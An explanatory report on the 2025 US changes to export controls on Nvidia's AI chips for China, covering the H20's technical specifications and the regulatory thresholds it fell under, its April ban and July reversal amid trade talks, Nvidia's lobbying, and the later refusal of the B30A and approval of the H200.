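# The US relaxation of AI chip export controls on China in 2025

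## What were the American controls on AI chips for China, and what was the H20?

In 2025 the United States changed its policy on selling artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China four times in nine months. In April the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, a weakened chip that the American company Nvidia had designed for Chinese buyers. In July it promised to allow sales again. In August it approved them on terms that gave the government 15 percent of the proceeds, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). In December it approved sales of the H200, which has over six times the H20's processing power, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. These changes raise the question of whether the administration was deliberately easing pressure on a rival to seek a stable coexistence, or trading away a policy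 for near-term returns. The answer depends partly on what controls the administration inherited and what it gave up.

### Chips, licences and the agency behind them

Chatbots and similar AI systems run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform enormous numbers of multiplications in parallel. Training builds a model by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, using a vast body of text. Inference runs the finished model for its users. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a technical survey, describes GPUs as the standard platform for both training and inference. Restricting a country's access to GPUs can therefore limit its ability both to build advanced models and to use them, though not necessarily by the same amount.

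The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes export controls and issues export licences under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). An export licence is government permission to sell a controlled item to a named buyer, and does not show that a sale took place. BIS's foreign direct product rules also cover certain goods that factories abroad make with American technology, which matters because many of Nvidia's chips come from Taiwan.

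The policy that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses to review licence applications often matters more than the licence requirement itself. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse unless there is a strong reason to grant. Under case-by-case review, they judge each application on its merits against listed conditions, so a switch to this policy can open a market without any change to the technical limits. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the bureau's founding rule on AI chips, used both. It set a presumption of denial for most applications and reserved case-by-case review for chipmaking items going to plants in China whose owners had their headquarters in the United States or certain partner countries. In those cases, BIS would weigh the level of the technology, the customers and the plant's compliance plans.

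### The 2022 controls and the chips that slipped under them

The US government imposed the first restrictions by letter. On 26 August 2022 it told Nvidia that it needed a licence, effective immediately, to export its A100 chip and the forthcoming H100 to China, Hong Kong and Russia, according to a company filing quoted in Shacknews' *NVIDIA (NVDA) exports to China have new U.S. government-imposed license requirements* (2022). An "is informed" letter like this one imposes a licence requirement on a single company without a published rule. *Trade Matters* (2022), the newsletter of the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, noted that BIS rarely used such letters. The legal ground in 2022 was the risk that the chips would reach a military user. BIS used the same kind of letter for the H20 in April 2025.

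BIS followed with a general rule on 7 October 2022. It said that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, to design and test weapons, including nuclear ones, and to monitor its citizens, and that it wanted to limit China's ability to develop AI for such purposes. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*, a July 2025 analysis by a research firm that follows China's economy, calls the approach "freeze-in-place". The United States would cap the chips that China could buy and try to widen its own lead, with little regard to whether Chinese firms could supply something equivalent. Under older practice, the availability of a similar product elsewhere had counted against a control.

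The October rule required a licence only for chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more and had a processing score of at least 4,800. The first condition targeted the training of large models, which developers do on thousands of chips that constantly pass results to one another. A chip that fell below either threshold needed no licence, and the first was easier for Nvidia to avoid. It made the A800 and H800 for China by cutting the speed of the link between chips to 400 GB/s, according to the Congressional Research Service. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (Liu 2026), a paper on running language models efficiently, lists the H800 with the same computing speed, memory and memory bandwidth as the H100. DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose models startled American investors in early 2025, used the H800 for its language model.

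In *Smart Decision or Big Shakedown?* (2025), written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, trade specialist William Reinsch regards this kind of response as entirely predictable. He gives the example of US tariffs imposed in 1983 on Japanese motorcycles with engines above 700 cubic centimetres; within months, dealers were selling models with 695 cc engines.

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed this loophole with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), announced that October. BIS explained that chips outside the first rule could provide "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models. It replaced the test of link speed with limits on total processing performance and performance density. Applications to export chips above the new limits to China faced a presumption of denial.

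### What the limits measured

Total processing performance (TPP) is a chip's arithmetic speed, weighted by the size of the numbers it handles:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS stands for trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second. Manufacturers count each step as two operations, which explains the 2 in the formula, so the score is the datasheet speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers scores 4,800, as does one that performs 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. The score uses only "dense" speeds, but Nvidia's datasheets often print a figure twice as high, which assumes that the chip can skip zeros in the data.

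The H100, H200 and H20 all belong to Nvidia's Hopper generation. Nvidia's datasheet for the H100, a full-strength Hopper chip, lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second with zero-skipping. The rate without it is half that, 1,979, which gives a score of 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, more than three times the limit of 4,800. The H800 has the same score, so it fell under the control as soon as BIS removed the link-speed test.

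Official figures for the H20 are harder to find. In *Do we have manual/datasheet for NVIDIA H20?*, a would-be buyer posting on Nvidia's developer forum as 12150073 could not find a datasheet and was told to ask the sales team. The figures in circulation agree with one another, though. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* gives 296 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 148 trillion at 16, and Liu measured 89 percent of that 8-bit speed on a working cluster of H20s. TweakTown's 8-bit and 16-bit figures yield the same score of 2,368 (296 × 8 or 148 × 16).

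| Chip | Dense 8-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | TPP | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s |
| H800 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s |
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s |
| H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s |

The first three rows follow Liu. The H200's row uses Nvidia's product page, with the speed halved in the same way, except for the bandwidth, which comes from *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*. MUFG's *AI Chart Weekly* (2025), a bank's market note, lists matching scores of 2,400 for the H20 and 15,800 for the H200.

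Why 2,368, when the main limit stood at 4,800? The answer lies in the second measure. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres, and BIS added it so that buyers could not simply assemble a large number of smaller chips into something equally powerful. The two measures together produced two tiers of control for data-centre chips:

- The upper tier took in any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and any with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. For China these faced the presumption of denial.
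- The lower tier took in chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Sellers could export these to China under a licence exception, but only after notifying BIS, which had 25 days to review the sale and could object.

A Hopper chip measures 814 square millimetres. If the H20 uses that whole area, as a cut-down H100 would, its density is 2,368 ÷ 814, or about 2.9, which is below the 3.2 threshold. Its TPP of 2,368 is also below the 2,400 threshold. The H20 therefore fell outside both tiers, and Nvidia did not even have to notify BIS of a sale. About 1.4 percent more speed would have put it in the lower tier. SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions*, written by industry analysts shortly before mass production, described Nvidia as "perfectly straddling the line" on both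 measures.

### What Nvidia cut and what it kept

Part of the reduction came from having fewer working processor blocks. The H20 has 78, according to *Exploiting What NVIDIA Profilers Hide* (2026), a paper on predicting GPU performance, while the version of the H100 in *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026) has 132. That is about 40 percent fewer, but the H20's arithmetic speed is 85 percent below that of a standard H100, so its blocks must also be slower. Dividing each chip's 16-bit speed by its number of blocks shows that an H20 block runs at less than a third of the speed of an H100 block.

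The 2023 limits did not cover memory, and the H20 has a fifth more memory capacity than the H100 and nearly a fifth more bandwidth, the rate at which the processor can fetch data. The new limits also no longer covered the link between chips, so Nvidia could give the H20 a link of 900 GB/s, compared with 400 GB/s on the A800, according to Guru3D's *NVIDIA Introduces New Product Line for China Adhering to US Export Regulations*. After the first rule, Nvidia had slowed the connections between chips but not their arithmetic; after the second, it slowed the arithmetic instead. In 2024 BIS placed China-wide controls on high-bandwidth memory, the stacked chips that give the H20 its bandwidth, but the H20 remained on sale with 96 GB of it.

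That memory is why a chip too slow for large training runs can still be good at inference. A language model handles a request in two phases. In the first, called prefill, it processes the entire prompt at once, and the chip's arithmetic speed limits how fast this happens. In the second, called decode, it generates the reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip must again fetch the model's weights and a stored record of the conversation from memory, and it does comparatively little arithmetic on them.

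According to Liu, an H100 running at full speed can perform about 590 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte from memory, and an H20 can perform about 74. A large model of DeepSeek's type needs only about 11 operations per byte when it decodes replies for 64 users at once, so both chips spend most of this phase waiting for data from memory. An H20 using 80 percent of its memory bandwidth uses just 12 percent of its arithmetic capacity. The capacity that Nvidia removed would therefore have gone unused in this phase, and the H20's faster memory makes it faster than the H100. Bandwidth alone would give it a lead of about 19 percent, and SemiAnalysis put the lead at over 20 percent for language-model inference.

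The H20's slow arithmetic does limit it in training, which, like prefill, processes large amounts of text in parallel and keeps the arithmetic units busy. A buyer would need nearly seven H20s to match the raw arithmetic of one H100. Rhodium Group therefore judges the H20 "ill-suited" to training large models but ideal for inference.

Calling the H20 ideal for inference may be too generous. *Exploiting What NVIDIA Profilers Hide* used a performance model to compare 180 variations on the H20's design, each serving a small language model of 8 billion parameters to 64 users. The best value came from a chip with 104 processor blocks instead of 78 and four memory stacks instead of six. The performance model predicted that this chip would produce a third more output than the H20 at about three-quarters of the cost. For that job, at least, the H20 has more memory bandwidth than its processor can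 use. An engineer free to design for inference would probably have balanced processing and memory differently, and the American limits strongly influenced the balance Nvidia chose. Chinese firms still put the chip to serious use. Liu describes a deployment by the financial technology company Ant Group and the research group LMSYS that serves DeepSeek's models on 16 H20s.

### The position in January 2025

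Nvidia's American rival AMD had a similarly scaled-down chip for the Chinese market, the MI308. The main Chinese alternative was Ascend, a line of AI chips from the technology company Huawei.

Nvidia could sell the H20 to ordinary Chinese customers without a licence, though separate restrictions still applied to blacklisted companies and military users. Stronger data-centre chips needed a licence, applications faced a presumption of denial, and Nvidia had received no licences to ship restricted products to China, according to Game Industry Library's summary of the company's annual report. In its last days, the Biden administration went further with its AI Diffusion Rule of 15 January 2025, which sorted countries into three tiers for access to advanced chips, partly to stop China from obtaining them or renting their computing power through third countries. The rule put China in the bottom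 tier and kept the presumption of denial.

Nvidia still sold $17 billion worth of products in China in the financial year that ended in January 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia, AMD to resume AI chip exports to China* (2025), although its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the controls had halved its revenue there. Demand for the H20 was rising. Fortune (2025) reported in February that DeepSeek's success had led Chinese firms to buy more of Nvidia's chips, and that some might be stocking up in case President Trump imposed further restrictions.

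## Why was the H20 stopped in April 2025 and allowed again in July?

Chinese firms that stocked up on the H20 had good reason to expect a ban. In January 2025, Republican chairman John Moolenaar and senior Democrat Raja Krishnamoorthi of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party warned the new administration that the chip could help China develop advanced AI, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US to Lift Export Curbs on Nvidia's H20 Chips to China* (2025). In February, Democratic Senator Elizabeth Warren and Republican Senator Josh Hawley jointly called for controls on the chip.

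By early April officials had prepared an export control on the H20. Feng and Allyn (2025), in *Trump administration backs off Nvidia's 'H20' chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner*, reported on 9 April that the White House had put it on hold. Their two unnamed sources dated the change to a $1 million-a-head dinner at President Trump's Florida club on 4 April, which Nvidia's Jensen Huang attended. One source said Nvidia had promised new investment in American AI data centres. On the day the report appeared, however, the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China.

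### The April letters

Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2025), filed with the US securities regulator on 15 April, states that the company needed a licence to export the H20 to China, Hong Kong, Macau and other places under a US arms embargo, or to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent there. The requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth (the speed of its links to other chips) or a combination of the two. Nvidia had slowed the H20's arithmetic to get under the 2023 limits on processing speed, but slowing it further would not have helped because the new requirement was based on bandwidth, which Nvidia had kept.

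The government's stated reason was the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nellis and Freifeld explained in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* that the H20's fast connections to memory and to other chips could make it useful in such machines, and that the United States had restricted chips for Chinese supercomputers since 2022. That restriction depended on how the chips would be used. Ordinary commercial buyers of H20s needed no licence, so BIS had no routine chance to ask what they were building. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argued that the Chinese company Tencent had very probably broken the rule already by putting H20s into a site where it trained a large model.

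A buyer needs relatively few chips to reach the supercomputer threshold. In a July letter from the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), Moolenaar put it at 200 petaflops (200 million billion operations per second), or roughly 4,550 H20s. He noted that a single American data centre, xAI's Colossus, held more than 200,000 GPUs. The case against Tencent is circumstantial because it relies on estimating the size of the cluster from the model that Tencent trained, but the concern about supercomputers was real and predated the trade war.

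On 14 April the government told Nvidia that the requirement would last "for the indefinite future". On the same day Nvidia announced plans to build up to $500 billion worth of AI servers in the United States over four years, but this evidently did not persuade the government to drop the requirement. The government imposed the same requirement on AMD's MI308, and AMD (2025) expected charges of up to about $800 million.

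Nvidia expected a charge of up to $5.5 billion for H20 stock and purchase commitments. In May, Nvidia (2025) announced that the actual charge was $4.5 billion, which reduced its gross margin for the quarter from 71.3 percent to 61.0 percent. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s that quarter before the letter arrived. It could not ship another $2.5 billion worth, and it expected to lose about $8 billion in H20 revenue in the next quarter. These three sums total $15.1 billion, close to the $16 billion of H20s that Chinese firms had reportedly bought in the first three months of the year. Much of that $16 billion was probably orders that Nvidia never filled. Nvidia did sell about $650 million worth of H20s to a customer outside China in the quarter after the charge, according to its *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025).

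### Why the control was easy to reverse

BIS had also used an "is informed" letter to restrict the A100 and H100 in August 2022, and it followed that letter with a general rule six weeks later. It issued no such rule after the letters of 9 April 2025, as Rhodium Group pointed out in July.

Miller & Chevalier's *Key Takeaways from New BIS Restrictions on AI Chips to China* (2025), a law firm's client alert, says that such a letter requires only that a BIS official privately inform the company of an unacceptable risk of diversion, or of other conduct contrary to American national security and foreign policy. The firm thought BIS had probably chosen letters to act quickly and stop Chinese stockpiling while it worked out a new policy. It expected that policy to be stricter, which was reasonable in April.

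BIS can withdraw a letter as quickly as it can send one, but to change a published rule it must publish another, and it normally explains both rules. In July the administration did not need to withdraw the letters, because it kept the licence requirement and promised to approve the applications. It also had no published review policy for the H20 to repeal. Moolenaar, who chaired the committee most concerned with the matter, had to ask the Commerce Department whether applications would face a presumption of denial or case-by-case review.

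Rhodium Group suggested that Washington could keep the licence requirement permanently and use it as leverage with Beijing, granting more or fewer licences as their dealings required. The requirement also gave the government leverage over Nvidia, which still needed its approval for every licence when officials asked for 15 percent of the H20 revenue in August.

### From promise to licence

Huang met Trump at the White House on 10 July and then travelled to China. In a letter to the Commerce Secretary, Krishnamoorthi and Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, cited a New York Times report that Trump had made up his mind by the end of the hour-long meeting (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2025). On 14 July Nvidia announced that it was applying to sell the H20 again and that the government had "assured" it of licences. AMD received similar assurances,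 according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia, AMD to Resume AI Chip Sales to China in US Reversal* (2025).

The assurance came before the review. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, later told investors that the government had begun reviewing licences for H20 sales in late July. Export Compliance Daily's *US Still Planning to Deny China ‘Highest-End’ Chip Tech* (2025) reported that Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said around the end of that month that the chips were not a "free-for-all sale" and that BIS would weigh the costs and benefits of each application. He hinted that the review would involve restrictions on military and intelligence users. Such a review could determine which customers got chips and how many, but was unlikely to reopen the question of whether to sell at all.

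On 8 August, two days after Huang met Trump again, a US official said the Commerce Department had started issuing licences. Reuters could not establish how many there were, which buyers they covered or what the chips were worth (*US starts issuing licences to Nvidia to export H20 chips to China*). Kress said that by 27 August a "select number" of Chinese customers had licences, but Nvidia had shipped nothing under them. She thought it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion worth of H20s that quarter if geopolitical problems eased.

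### What officials said, and when

In the spring, China suspended exports of seven rare earths and the magnets made from them in retaliation for American tariffs, according to NTD's *Nvidia's AI Chip Sales to China Tied to Rare Earths Trade Talks* (2025). On 9 June, while negotiators were meeting in London, a senior administration official said that the United States was willing to lift controls on certain chips if China approved rare earth exports. The Treasury Secretary denied this two days later. Export Compliance Daily's *US Not Easing Chip Export Controls to Get China’s Critical Minerals* (2025) reports both statements. The table lists the denial with the other official explanations. Its last two entries come from Export Compliance Daily's *Lutnick* (2025) and *Nvidia AMD Chip Arrangement Could Be Beta Test for Future Export Deals* (2025).

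| Date | Speaker | Explanation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 April | US government, to Nvidia | Buyers might use the H20 in a Chinese supercomputer or divert it to one | Nvidia |
| 11 June | Scott Bessent, Treasury Secretary, to a Senate subcommittee | There is no exchange of chips for rare earths; the H20 control shows the administration doing "just the opposite" | Export Compliance Daily |
| 12 June | Jeffrey Kessler, head of BIS, to a House committee | BIS imposes controls for national security and foreign policy; he had approved none for leverage in trade talks | House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats |
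| 15 July | Bessent, on Bloomberg TV | The control was a "negotiating chip" in Geneva and London; Huawei and others already have an equivalent chip | Export Compliance Daily |
| 15 July | Howard Lutnick, Commerce Secretary, on CNBC | The United States promised to resume sales as part of the "magnets deal"; sales keep Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology | NTD |
| 15 July | David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, on a Bloomberg podcast | The H20 is a "heavily deprecated chip", and its return was part of the trade negotiation | Export Compliance Daily |
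| 23 July | Lutnick, on Bloomberg TV | The chip looked powerful at first, but is now Nvidia's fourth-best and comparable to Huawei's best | Export Compliance Daily |
| 13 August | Bessent, on Bloomberg TV | H20 sales raise no national security issue | Export Compliance Daily |

Bessent's denial of a quid pro quo in June is hard to reconcile with Lutnick's account in July. Lutnick said of the Chinese side that "we told them that we would start to resell them". The London talks had ended when Bessent testified, so he may have denied a promise that American negotiators had just made. They may instead have made it later, or he may have meant "quid pro quo" narrowly. When an interviewer asked him the same question on 15 July, he did not repeat the denial and said it was "all part of a mosaic". Bessent had also called the chip "very upper-end" in June, but five weeks later Sacks was calling it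 deprecated.

Krishnamoorthi and Meeks argued that the talk of a negotiating chip also contradicted Kessler's sworn testimony, but that is less clear. Kessler was answering a question about why BIS imposes controls, and Bessent was describing how the administration had used one. A government can restrict a chip because it fears a supercomputer and then, two months later, give up the restriction for something it wants more. Lutnick's remarks are compatible with that sequence. According to the transcript Wccftech printed, he said on CNBC that the administration "held it up" and then put the chip in the magnets deal. On 23 July he added that officials had at first thought it "a pretty powerful chip". Rhodium Group took the July statements as a claim that the ban had been a bargaining chip all along, which is somewhat more than officials said on record.

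The Huawei argument does not fit easily with the trade argument either. Bessent reasoned that if Chinese manufacturers already had an equivalent chip, a ban would only cost Nvidia sales and push customers towards other suppliers. In that case the United States should sell the H20 whether or not China releases any magnets, and China has little reason to make concessions for it. Beijing might still want the H20 because Huawei could not make enough chips, but then the Chinese chips would be equivalent only in quality, and the sales would add to China's computing power.

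None of the July statements dealt with supercomputers. Officials did not claim that the risk had gone away or that BIS had reassessed it, and the H20 was still as suitable for supercomputers as it had been in April. By August, when Bessent dismissed the security issue altogether, the administration had in effect dropped its original reason for the restriction without explaining what had been wrong with it.

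Rhodium Group noted that the letter to Nvidia went out on 9 April, the day Washington raised tariffs on China to 125 percent and shortly after China had placed seven rare earths under export control. The trade war may explain why the White House stopped hesitating that day, but officials had already been preparing the ban for months. Members of both parties had asked for it before the tariffs, and Chinese firms were buying H20s as fast as they could.

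The trade explanation fits July better, because the senior official described the offer on 9 June, before the reversal, so it cannot be an excuse made up afterwards. Similarly, BIS imposed a licence requirement on chip-design software in May and lifted it in July, after China agreed to resume licensing magnets for American firms, according to the Congressional Research Service. Policy experts who spoke to S&P Global (2025) saw the H20 decision as the same kind of exchange.

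BIS lifted its restrictions on the software on 2 July, but Nvidia did not announce the H20's return until 14 July, four days after Huang had seen the president. If American negotiators had promised the chip in London, Washington had still not acted on that promise a month later. The most likely explanation is that the talks made Washington willing to concede H20 sales, and that Huang's visit determined when, and perhaps whether, it did. The claim about Huang's visit depends heavily on the New York Times account of the meeting.

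### Nvidia's lobbying

Huang had been working towards that decision since the spring. He travelled with Trump, testified before Congress and courted allies inside the White House, according to the New York Times article excerpted in OODA Loop's *How Nvidia's Jensen Huang Persuaded Trump to Sell A.I. Chips to China*. China had supplied 13 percent of Nvidia's 2024 revenue and 24 percent of AMD's, according to *Market opens for Nvidia and AMD GPUs*, a newsletter item on the reversal.

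Huang argued that controls would force Chinese developers to build their own technology and so undermine the American lead. In May he said that the controls had already cut Nvidia's share of the Chinese market from 95 percent to 50 percent. Lutnick's remark about addicted developers and Bessent's warning about driving customers elsewhere were versions of the same argument, and Rhodium Group observed that the administration had adopted Nvidia's basic case. Officials may have reached that view without Huang's help, since it was common in the chip industry long before 2025.

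Nvidia also spent more on lobbying, though not much by its industry's standards. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, citing Bloomberg, puts the company's 2025 total at $4.9 million, seven times its 2024 figure. Meta spent $26.29 million and Amazon $17.89 million, although Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Fuels Tech’s $109 Million Lobbying Surge to Woo Trump* (2026) singled out Nvidia in its headline. Even ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok and a buyer of H20s, spent $8.3 million in Washington, according to Issue One's *Armies of lobbyists helped Big Tech rack up victories*. Axios' *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying spending* (2025) said in July that Nvidia was winning in Washington while spending less than the other tech giants. Nvidia's $4.9 million also covers the five months after the H20 decision, so only part of it could have affected that decision.

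Huang's personal access to Trump probably mattered more, but it did not always work. The dinner in April and the $500 billion of planned servers did not prevent the ban, or at best delayed it by days. The meetings in July and August each came within four days of a decision in Nvidia's favour. Between April and July, the government had found a use for the H20 in its talks with China, so negotiators could now present what Huang wanted as part of a deal. Huang played down his role when reporters in Beijing asked him about it on 16 July, according to Newsday (2025).

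### The objections

Moolenaar wrote to Lutnick four days after Nvidia's announcement. He thought officials should compare the H20 with the chips Chinese firms could make in quantity, rather than call it Nvidia's fourth-best chip, because China could not buy the better ones. He judged the H20 far superior to the Chinese chips. He proposed a limit that would move with Chinese technology and stay slightly above it, rather than a permanent freeze. He also requested a briefing by 8 August on what had changed since April. News of the first licences broke that day.

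More than 20 former officials and researchers called the reversal a "strategic misstep" in a letter quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Lawmakers, Former Officials Call on Trump to Reverse Decision* (2025). They included Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, and Liza Tobin, who handled China at the National Security Council under both Trump and Biden. The signatories argued that the latest gains in AI came from inference, and that the H20 was better at it than the banned H100. The H20 is better at generating replies, but not at reading long prompts. The signatories also expected China's military to use the chips, even though the largest buyers were nominally civilian.

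The same letter argued that every H20 used scarce manufacturing resources that could have gone into chips for American developers. This argument is weaker for the H20s that Nvidia had already made and written off than for new production, since Nvidia was telling Chinese customers that it could not quickly make more because TSMC, its manufacturer in Taiwan, lacked the capacity.

Moolenaar wrote that the H20 had directly enabled DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, and Senator Jeanne Shaheen made a similar claim in her letter to Lutnick. But DeepSeek had used the H800 for its language model, and Feng and Allyn describe the H20 only as one of the company's chips. The H20 may have mattered more for running DeepSeek's models than for building them.

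Critics also objected to how the administration had made the decision. Krishnamoorthi and Meeks pointed out that the Export Control Reform Act allows controls for national security and foreign policy reasons, and that the process involves several departments. They wrote that if Trump had decided within an hour of sitting down with Huang, he could hardly have consulted the Secretaries of Commerce, Defense, State and Energy. The administration could reply that securing rare earths is foreign policy, though its officials had not described the April control that way. Five Democratic senators, led by Chuck Schumer, complained that the administration had not consulted Congress and said the country should not be "trading away key technological advantages" in a trade negotiation.

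The United States had historically kept national security controls out of trade talks. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, said that China had been trying for more than 40 years to make those controls negotiable. "They have finally succeeded," he wrote. Washington was also pressing its allies to limit their own sales of chipmaking equipment to China, and Padilla expected them to wonder why they should give up business to support controls that the United States was prepared to trade away.

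## How did the H200 come to be approved, and on what conditions?

In the autumn of 2025 Nvidia had licences for the H20 and was pressing to sell China a much stronger chip, the B30A, a reduced version of Blackwell. Bishop (2025), in *Xi-Trump meeting; US to sell Nvidia B30A chips to China*, quoted an Institute for Progress estimate that the B30A would be more than 12 times as powerful as the H20 and more than 18 times over the American control thresholds. The first figure implies a total processing performance (TPP) above 28,400, about 80 percent higher than that of the H200, the full-strength Hopper chip that Trump approved in December. The second figure seems to be based on the lowest threshold in the 2023 rule, 1,600. The B30A's TPP would have been about six times the main limit of 4,800.

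### The refusal of the B30A

Trump had hinted over the summer that he might allow the sale. Before meeting Xi Jinping in South Korea on 30 October, he called Blackwell "super-duper" and suggested he might bring it up, according to Evertiq's *Trump-Xi meeting leaves Nvidia Blackwell chips off the table* (2025). His advisers talked him out of it. *Trump officials torpedoed Nvidia’s push to export AI chips to China* (Wei, Ramkumar and Whelan, 2025) reported that Trump wanted to discuss a request from Huang, but that Secretary of State Marco Rubio and other top officials told him the sales would threaten national security by strengthening China's AI data centres. Trade Representative Jamieson Greer and Lutnick also opposed the sales.

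Greer and Lutnick are the surprising names on that list. Lutnick had defended the H20's return in July and helped lead the trade talks. The people handling those talks argued against offering Blackwell even as the administration prepared other concessions to Xi in return for rare-earth magnets, which suggests that officials did not regard every chip as something to trade.

Trump and the officials who spoke to Wei and colleagues agree that he did not discuss Blackwell sales with Xi. Trump said that they had talked about chips, and that China would be speaking to Nvidia and others about "taking chips". Bloomberg's *Trump Says Nvidia Chip Talks With Xi Didn’t Cover Blackwell* (2025) noted that Beijing had been discouraging Chinese firms from buying the weaker processors that Washington had already approved, so the two leaders may have discussed whether China would accept those. All of this comes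 from the American side. According to Free Malaysia Today's *Despite expectations, Trump did not discuss Nvidia’s Blackwell chip with Xi* (2025), a person in China familiar with discussions in the market said the B30A would still be considered there if Washington allowed it.

Huang said the next day that he hoped to sell Blackwell chips in China "someday" but had no current plans to, according to Fortune (2025). A week after the summit, the journalist Qianer Liu reported in *U.S. to Block Nvidia's Sale of Scaled-Back AI Chips to China* that the White House had told other agencies it would not permit sales of the B30A to China. Nvidia had already given samples to several Chinese customers. According to a summary in Business Recorder (2025), customers could train large language models on big clusters of the chip, and Nvidia was changing its design in the hope that the administration would reconsider.

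### Why officials settled on the H200

Refusing the B30A left a wide gap between the H20 and Blackwell, and Trump's advisers spent weeks discussing which chips in between to allow. When the press first reported the discussions, sources warned that the talks might never lead to a licence, according to Capital Brief's *Trump team considers selling Nvidia H200 chips to China*.

The fullest account of the decision is Bloomberg's *Trump’s Reprieve for Nvidia’s H200 Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025), which relies on one unnamed person familiar with the deliberations. Officials considered options ranging from exporting no AI chips to China to exporting all of them to flood the market and overwhelm Huawei. They chose to release the H200 and keep Nvidia's latest chips for American customers, which they thought would give those customers an 18-month lead in available chips. A Reuters report carried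 by LexisNexis also describes the H200 as a compromise. Officials believed that allowing no AI chip exports to China would help Huawei sell its own chips there.

Officials reportedly went as far as approving the H200 because of Huawei's progress. They had studied CloudMatrix 384, a Huawei system that links 384 Ascend chips, and concluded that it performed as well as Nvidia's NVL72, which uses Blackwell chips. They also expected Huawei to be able to make a few million Ascend 910C chips in 2026. In June, the American estimate for 2025 had been just 200,000 Ascend chips. Officials reasoned that if Chinese firms could soon buy comparable systems at home, selling them American chips carried less risk and might keep Chinese developers on American technology.

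Both findings are open to doubt. CloudMatrix matches the Nvidia system by using more than five times as many chips, so the comparison is weak evidence of how Huawei's chips compare one for one. The production estimate was also far above others. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, used two forecasts for 2026: 300,000 910C chips from SemiAnalysis, and 600,000 plus 100,000 of a newer model from Bloomberg.

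If Huawei's systems equalled Blackwell, withholding Blackwell would not preserve much of a lead, and Chinese developers would have little technical reason to choose the older H200. The policy makes more sense if Huawei could build good systems but too few of them, or if developers valued Nvidia's software enough to accept an older chip. According to Advisor Perspectives' *China Rejecting Nvidia’s H200 Chips* (2025), Sacks said the plan had been to take market share from Huawei by selling "not the best but lagging chips", though he thought Beijing had already seen through it.

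In July, officials had explained the return of the H20 partly as an exchange for magnets. Bloomberg's source described the H200 approval as a decision about how to compete with Huawei, and Bloomberg's account mentions neither magnets nor any wish to ease the rivalry with China. Lobbying again came shortly before the decision, as Huang had met Trump privately in Washington a few days earlier.

### The announcement of 8 December

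Trump announced on social media that Nvidia could sell the H200 to "approved customers" in China and that the US government would take 25 percent. The deal excluded Blackwell and its successor, Rubin. The same approach would apply to AMD, Intel and other American companies, according to Lokmat Times' *US will allow NVIDIA to ship H200 products to approved customers*.

Trump also said he had told Xi about the sale, and that "President Xi responded positively!" *Trump says he'll allow Nvidia to sell advanced chips to 'approved customers'* (Boak, 2025) attributes the remark to Trump alone. The remark shows that Trump wanted people to think Beijing welcomed the sale, but not that Xi had agreed to let Chinese firms buy the chips.

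The post did not specify how many chips could be sold, and it gave no conditions beyond a promise to protect national security. The Commerce Department was still "finalizing the details". The post also did not change the regulations, so applications to sell the H200 still faced a presumption of denial.

### What the January rule requires

Five weeks later, BIS changed the review policy with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which it released on 13 January and put into force on 15 January. Unlike the letters on the H20, this policy was published, but BIS did not first invite public comment, which the export control law does not require. In *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, said that sales "under controlled conditions" would strengthen the American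 technology ecosystem.

If an application meets the conditions, BIS reviews it case by case and may still deny it. Otherwise, the presumption of denial applies. The applicant can file the certifications with the application or promise to supply them before export, so BIS can begin and perhaps finish its review before receiving them.

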